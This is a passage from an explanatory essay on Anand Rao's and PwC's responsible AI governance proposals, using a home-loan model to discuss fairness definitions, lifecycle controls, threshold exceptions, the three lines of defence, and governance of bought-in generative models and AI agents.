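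The practical point doesn't depend on the proof. Suppose that next year 50 of the 100 women who apply to the invented company are qualified. With the same error rates, the model would select 50 women, and the ratio would rise from 0.72 to 0.86. The company would then pass the four-fifths test without having changed anything, and a different set of applicants could make it fail again. The law behind the test may also change within weeks. A company has to choose a definition because a model needs a threshold when it launches, but it should treat the choice as provisional and set a date to review it.

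### Who decides when people disagree?

The PwC texts differ on who decides. Golbin and Axente write that contextualisation would require the main stakeholders to define what fairness means for them. Rao and Golbin leave the choice of definition to "you, as the business leaders". The August article says a company may need discussions to reconcile conflicting needs, but it doesn't say who decides if those discussions fail.

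By default, the company decides what a principle requires. It owns the model and can launch it over an applicant's objection, even when it has fully documented the links to human rights. In the credit card example, only the marketing and risk teams must be able to accept the result. The six questions include applicants as people who will feel the consequences and may receive an explanation, but nobody asks for their agreement.

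Rejected applicants have limited power, and most of it comes from outside the company. Under Title VII, an applicant who can show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact can make the employer prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less unequal effects. The court decides, and it doesn't have to accept the employer's preferred definition of fairness.

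The Office of Legal Counsel's reading would make such cases harder to win. It presumes that selection procedures are job-related, and applicants would have to produce specific evidence of a better alternative, which is difficult for someone who has never seen the model. If that reading prevails, employers will control more of the choice, and it will matter more whether applicants have a say before launch. A company could give them a say by letting an outside panel that includes their representatives veto a definition of fairness, though none of the three PwC articles suggests this.

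## Which processes, roles and controls did Rao propose across the AI lifecycle?

In July 2019 PwC launched its Responsible AI Toolkit, a collection of frameworks, questionnaires and software for companies that build or use AI. The press release, PwC's *Leaders Need to Take Responsibility for, and Action on, Responsible AI Practices* (2019), named five dimensions that a company should work on. In the definitions that PwC gave in its guide that year, they are:

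- **Governance:** who is accountable for an AI system, and which controls track its performance.
- **Ethics and regulation:** whether the system is morally defensible as well as legal.
- **Interpretability and explainability:** whether the people who run the system, and the people it affects, can understand its decisions.
- **Robustness and security:** whether it performs reliably, resists attack and is safe to use.
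- **Bias and fairness:** whether its decisions are fair under a specific definition that the company has clearly communicated.

PwC treats governance as the foundation for the other four, because test results have no effect unless someone has the authority to hold back the model.

Rao and his co-authors illustrated robustness in PwC India's *With AI's great power comes great responsibility* (2019) with a model that gives different credit scores to two people who have the same income but apply at different times. The example works only if the two match in everything else that matters for credit, such as debts, but it suggests an easy test: submitting the same application twice and comparing the scores.

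Rao's November 2021 article in AIwire is his fullest account of when a company should examine these dimensions and what it should write down.

### One home-loan model, from catalogue to retirement

Rao's first step is to catalogue every AI model the company uses, along with the applications that contain it and the physical, emotional or financial harm it could cause. The entry for the bank's home-loan model might record that it will assess applications from the online form and could reject people who would have repaid. Ideally the bank writes this entry before development starts. It also needs entries for the models it already runs, because a tool that one department bought on its own might otherwise never be checked.

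The next stage is scoping, when the team compares what the business needs with the data available. At the design stage, the team works out how the model will fit into the larger application. The bank, for example, has to decide whether to refuse applicants with low scores automatically or send their files to a loan officer. Rao doesn't tie a separate document to either stage, but this is when the team chooses a definition of fairness and begins assessing the model's risks and social impact. He wants those assessments reviewed but doesn't say by whom.

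As the team explores its data, it fills in a datasheet, which records why and how the data was collected and its recommended uses. In a good datasheet for the bank's lending records, the team would note that they show repayments only for people who received loans. The bank doesn't know how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid, so a model trained on these records may repeat the bank's past mistakes about such applicants.

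The team must also choose which facts about an applicant the model may use. In The Innovator's 2019 *Interview Of The Week*, Rao gave the example of a postal code, which often correlates with ethnicity. He considered its use in a mortgage model legal but ethically wrong, and said a company must decide whether to use such a variable, what that would cost and whether it could justify the choice to a regulator. However, using postal codes this way can be illegal in the United States, where the law has long prohibited redlining, or refusing loans in a neighbourhood because of its residents' race.

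Once the team has built the model, a model card describes the algorithm, its intended use and any ethical considerations. The bank might write on its card that the model is for scoring individual home buyers and should not be used for small businesses. Rao was recommending existing tools, since researchers had proposed datasheets and model cards in 2018.

Testing checks whether the model meets its acceptance criteria, the thresholds it must reach before deployment. Rao's list covers performance, interpretability, explainability, fairness, safety, control, security, privacy, robustness and reproducibility. He gives no numbers, so the bank has to set its own. It might allow the model to refuse women at most two percentage points more often than men with similar finances. Agreeing on this figure before testing matters because a team that has already seen a gap of four points will be tempted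 to set the limit at five. Project managers call such a checkpoint a stage gate, a term Rao used in the title of another article, *Six stage gates to a successful AI governance*.

If the model passes, the bank deploys it and starts monitoring. Rao told Fiddler AI that monitoring a model takes more work than monitoring ordinary software, which should keep performing as advertised after passing its tests until the specification changes. A model can become less accurate without any change to its code, because its training data did not represent real users or because people's behaviour or the wider world changed. If interest rates rise from 3 to 7 per cent, more borrowers with the same income will default, and a model trained on data from the low-rate years will underestimate how many.

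The company then retrains, refines or retires the model. Borrowers may take years to default on a home loan, so the bank should also watch for earlier signs that the model's predictions may fail, such as a change in applicants' incomes or refusal rates. Retiring a model requires someone who knows how to switch it off. In PwC's 2019 survey, 39 per cent of respondents with AI at scale were only "somewhat" sure they could stop it if it went wrong.

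### How strict should the process be?

A company with hundreds of models can't give each one the same attention. Rao offered Fiddler AI two aids for deciding which ones need it most. The first is a set of five dimensions of AI risk, separate from the toolkit's five:

| Risk dimension | What the bank would ask about its home-loan model |
|---|---|
| Time | Could it cause harm soon, or only over many years? |
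| Stakeholders | Who benefits from it, and who else does it affect? |
| Sector | Does lending carry risks that other industries do not face? |
| Use case | What exactly could go wrong? "Reputational risk" is too vague an answer. |
| Sociotechnical | How do loan officers use the score, and what does the screen show them? |

The second is a harm assessment, in which the team asks how many people will use the model and how an error would affect them. A badly targeted advertisement is a minor harm, losing a job or a loan is worse, and a wrong medical assessment may be worse still. Potentially harmful models go through a rigorous process, and teams have more room to experiment with harmless ones.

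The number of users can understate how many people a model affects. Perhaps fifty loan officers will use the bank's model, but its errors will affect thousands of applicants who never see it. The team can correct for this by asking the stakeholder question. Rao also gives no rule for turning the answers into a level of scrutiny, so two teams could assess the same model and choose different processes.

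Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci (2026), in *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance*, describe a global bank that has such a rule. A committee places each use of AI in a high, medium or low risk tier, according to its effect on customers, the regulations that apply, the sensitivity of the data and the type of model. Each tier has mandatory controls, such as independent validation or reviews at set intervals after launch. The committee also records who may approve changes to the model.

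Rao told The Innovator that companies should begin by updating their existing risk and governance processes rather than starting new efforts that cost millions of dollars.

### Who can relax a threshold?

Rao wrote in AIwire that a model that fails its acceptance criteria should not go into use as it stands. He accepted that some businesses would relax a threshold and use the model anyway, but only in exceptional cases. In his view, the business sponsor (the manager who commissioned the model) or the product owner (who is responsible for the product that contains it) should make that decision, not the data scientists.

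It makes sense to keep the decision away from the data scientists, because they would be judging their own work and may not know what a delay costs. It is also easier to hold one named manager responsible than a whole team.

But the sponsor usually gains from deployment. Suppose the home-loan model refuses women five percentage points more often than men with similar finances, when the limit is two, and the sponsor's bonus depends on launching by summer. A bad exception would harm the women who lose out on loans, and most of them would never hear of it. Rao's article doesn't define an exceptional case, require a written reason or set an end date for the exception.

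An exception could still be right. If the bank's loan officers currently refuse women eight points more often than men, launching the model would reduce the unfairness even though it fails the test. Because a sponsor would have a strong incentive to make this argument, someone with no stake in the launch should check the figures.

### The three lines of defence

Rao proposed using the three lines of defence to check people's work. He described them to Fiddler AI, borrowing from model risk management, the established practice in finance of independently validating and monitoring models.

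The three lines also have a history in banking. According to Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, their origins are unclear, but a committee of banking supervisors suggested something similar in 1999, and the first explicit mentions date from around 2003. They became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Schuett also collected the main criticisms of the three lines.

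| Line | Rao's description | Weakness that critics report |
|---|---|---|
| First | The data scientists and engineers who build the model understand what they are building and look out for risks. | Companies have often rewarded the first line for putting profit ahead of caution. |
| Second | A compliance group, close to the engineers but independent, measures accuracy, examines the training data and tests the model on data kept out of training. | It can be too close to the people seeking profit, or lack the skill to challenge them. |
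| Third | Internal audit examines the whole process, from development to monitoring. | It depends on the knowledge of individual auditors and often steps in too late. |

Rao doesn't place the sponsor in any of the three lines. Schuett puts operational managers in the first line because they are responsible for both the product and its risks. If the sponsor counts as one of these managers, the sponsor's exception is a first-line decision that the other two lines should question.

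The second line and internal audit may not be able to do much about it. Rao's second line checks and measures, but he doesn't give it the power to stop a launch. Internal audit might notice that one sponsor had granted six exceptions in a year, but probably only after all six models were in use. Both groups also rely on what the first line tells them. Schuett, who thought an earlier article by Rao and Golbin "only scratches the surface" of the three lines, has internal audit report directly to the board of directors. The board can overrule a sponsor, but rarely in time for a particular launch.

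Banks have gone further than Rao. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US regulators, replaced guidance from 2011. It recommends "effective challenge" by reviewers who have the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective and enough influence to get it changed. If a bank puts a model into use before validation is complete because of an urgent business need, the regulators advise it to tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and to consider restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance is not binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

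At the global bank that Lanzolla and colleagues describe, an exception needs explicit approval from both the business and the risk function. The bank built the required steps into its credit-approval system, so relationship managers can't skip them. Requiring a second signature is a small change to Rao's rule and a clear improvement, though an imperfect one, because risk managers are biased too. They can expect blame if a bad model does harm, but they are seldom blamed for delaying a good one by a year.

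### Do these controls reduce harm?

Rao presents the three lines as a simple and effective way to start, but gives no figures to support this. Schuett looked for evidence in 2022 and found no high-quality study of whether the three lines reduce risk in any industry. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors who knew the model, 75 per cent said their organisation followed it. That popularity is weak evidence of effectiveness, since companies may keep a familiar arrangement whether or not it works.

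The research on internal audit alone is somewhat better. Schuett cites a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, which found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. But managers may simply feel safer after an audit. Other studies link internal audit to better prevention and detection of fraud. None of this research shows that fewer customers came to harm.

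Lanzolla and colleagues provide more recent examples from interviews at seven organisations, mostly in finance. At one bank, the risk team ran each new model for lending to mid-sized businesses on 100 existing client files, and relationship managers compared its recommendations with their own. Unlike completing a model card, this tested the model's behaviour. The bank approved a model only after staff understood the disagreements and found the level of agreement acceptable.

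A sample of 100 randomly chosen files can miss a serious error. If a model makes such an error in 1 per cent of cases, there is about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the sample contains none. The bank would need roughly 300 files for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If the relationship managers share a prejudice with the model, their agreement will count in the model's favour.

These cases support the claim that controls can find faults, but they don't measure how much harm the controls prevent. A large bank could introduce independent review in half of its business units first, then compare complaints and overturned refusals with those in the other half. Schuett therefore seems too pessimistic in thinking that the lack of evidence is partly unavoidable because nobody can run randomised trials on how a company organises itself.

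### When the company cannot inspect the model

Rao wrote his 2021 article for companies that build their own models. Suppose the bank now buys access to a general language model to read applicants' documents and summarize them for loan officers. The bank can't fill in a datasheet for training data it has never seen, and it can't fully explain why a summary left out an applicant's second income.

Rao has since acknowledged part of this problem. In Siwicki's interview with him, *How to apply responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare*, he said that generative AI could do more harm than traditional AI, was harder to explain and might give wrong answers in a confident tone. He called for more extensive governance and rigorous testing in different contexts. He has also described how hard that is for companies when the tools keep changing. In a comment on Carnegie Mellon University's website,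 he said "they need stability" and asked that everything not change "every two weeks".

When the bank cannot inspect the inside of a model, the most useful change is to test its outputs more heavily. Lanzolla and colleagues call this "ex-post alignment": checking results against ethical, legal and expert standards once the system is running. At Microsoft, evaluators compare the outputs of high-stakes models with written policies on, for example, what counts as fair, and independent reviewers confirm where a model falls short. The same prompt can produce different answers, so the bank should run each test file several times. It should also keep the files and repeat the whole test whenever the supplier changes the model.

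Lanzolla and colleagues are less convincing about which systems need ex-post alignment. They assign it to systems that keep learning in use, yet they note that many generative models do not. The bank's difficulty is that it cannot see how the model works, whether or not the model is still learning.

Finance offers less of a template here than it did for Rao's original process. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, banks should validate bought-in models even when the vendor withholds the code, data or method. But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so each bank must work out suitable controls from its own risk practices. Rao had turned to model risk management because it was tried and tested, but bank regulators don't yet treat it that way for generative and agentic AI.

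### When the system acts for the company

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, with limited human direction. In a survey of more than 500 data professionals, Anandarajan (2026) found that 41 per cent of organisations used agents in daily operations, while 27 per cent considered their governance mature enough to manage them. If both figures cover the same organisations, at least 14 per cent used agents but did not consider their governance mature enough.

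Suppose the bank's agent can request documents, correct customer records and send refusal letters. Rao's acceptance criteria include safety and control, but his process is designed around a model that produces a score. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, points out that agents may take irreversible actions, follow open-ended paths to a decision and need wider access to data. The bank would therefore need to test the agent's actions as well as the accuracy of its answers, and limit what it can do without approval.

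Errors can also spread from one system to another. If the agent misreads an applicant's salary and changes the customer record to match, the bank's credit card and insurance models may use the wrong figure too. Lanzolla and colleagues recommend mapping the connections between systems, including those outside the company. Rao's catalogue is a good starting point because it already lists the applications that contain each model. The bank would have to add which systems each model can change and which other systems rely on the result.

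Organizations have to assign responsibility along the same connections. Lanzolla and colleagues describe a bank whose fraud model predicted well, but whose staff sent alerts to the wrong team or left them unresolved because nobody was responsible for the next step. The bank mapped the process and made a specific team responsible for each decision. An agent that passes work between departments could cause the same confusion much faster.

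Rao told Siwicki that most healthcare AI should have a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in the decision. That is harder when the system works quickly. Nasdaq's market surveillance can generate hundreds of high-risk alerts per second, according to Lanzolla and colleagues, and surges in volume severely strain the staff who review them. If the home-loan agent asked for approval at every step, loan officers would soon click "yes" without reading. The bank would do better to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as refusing a loan or sending an applicant's data to another company.
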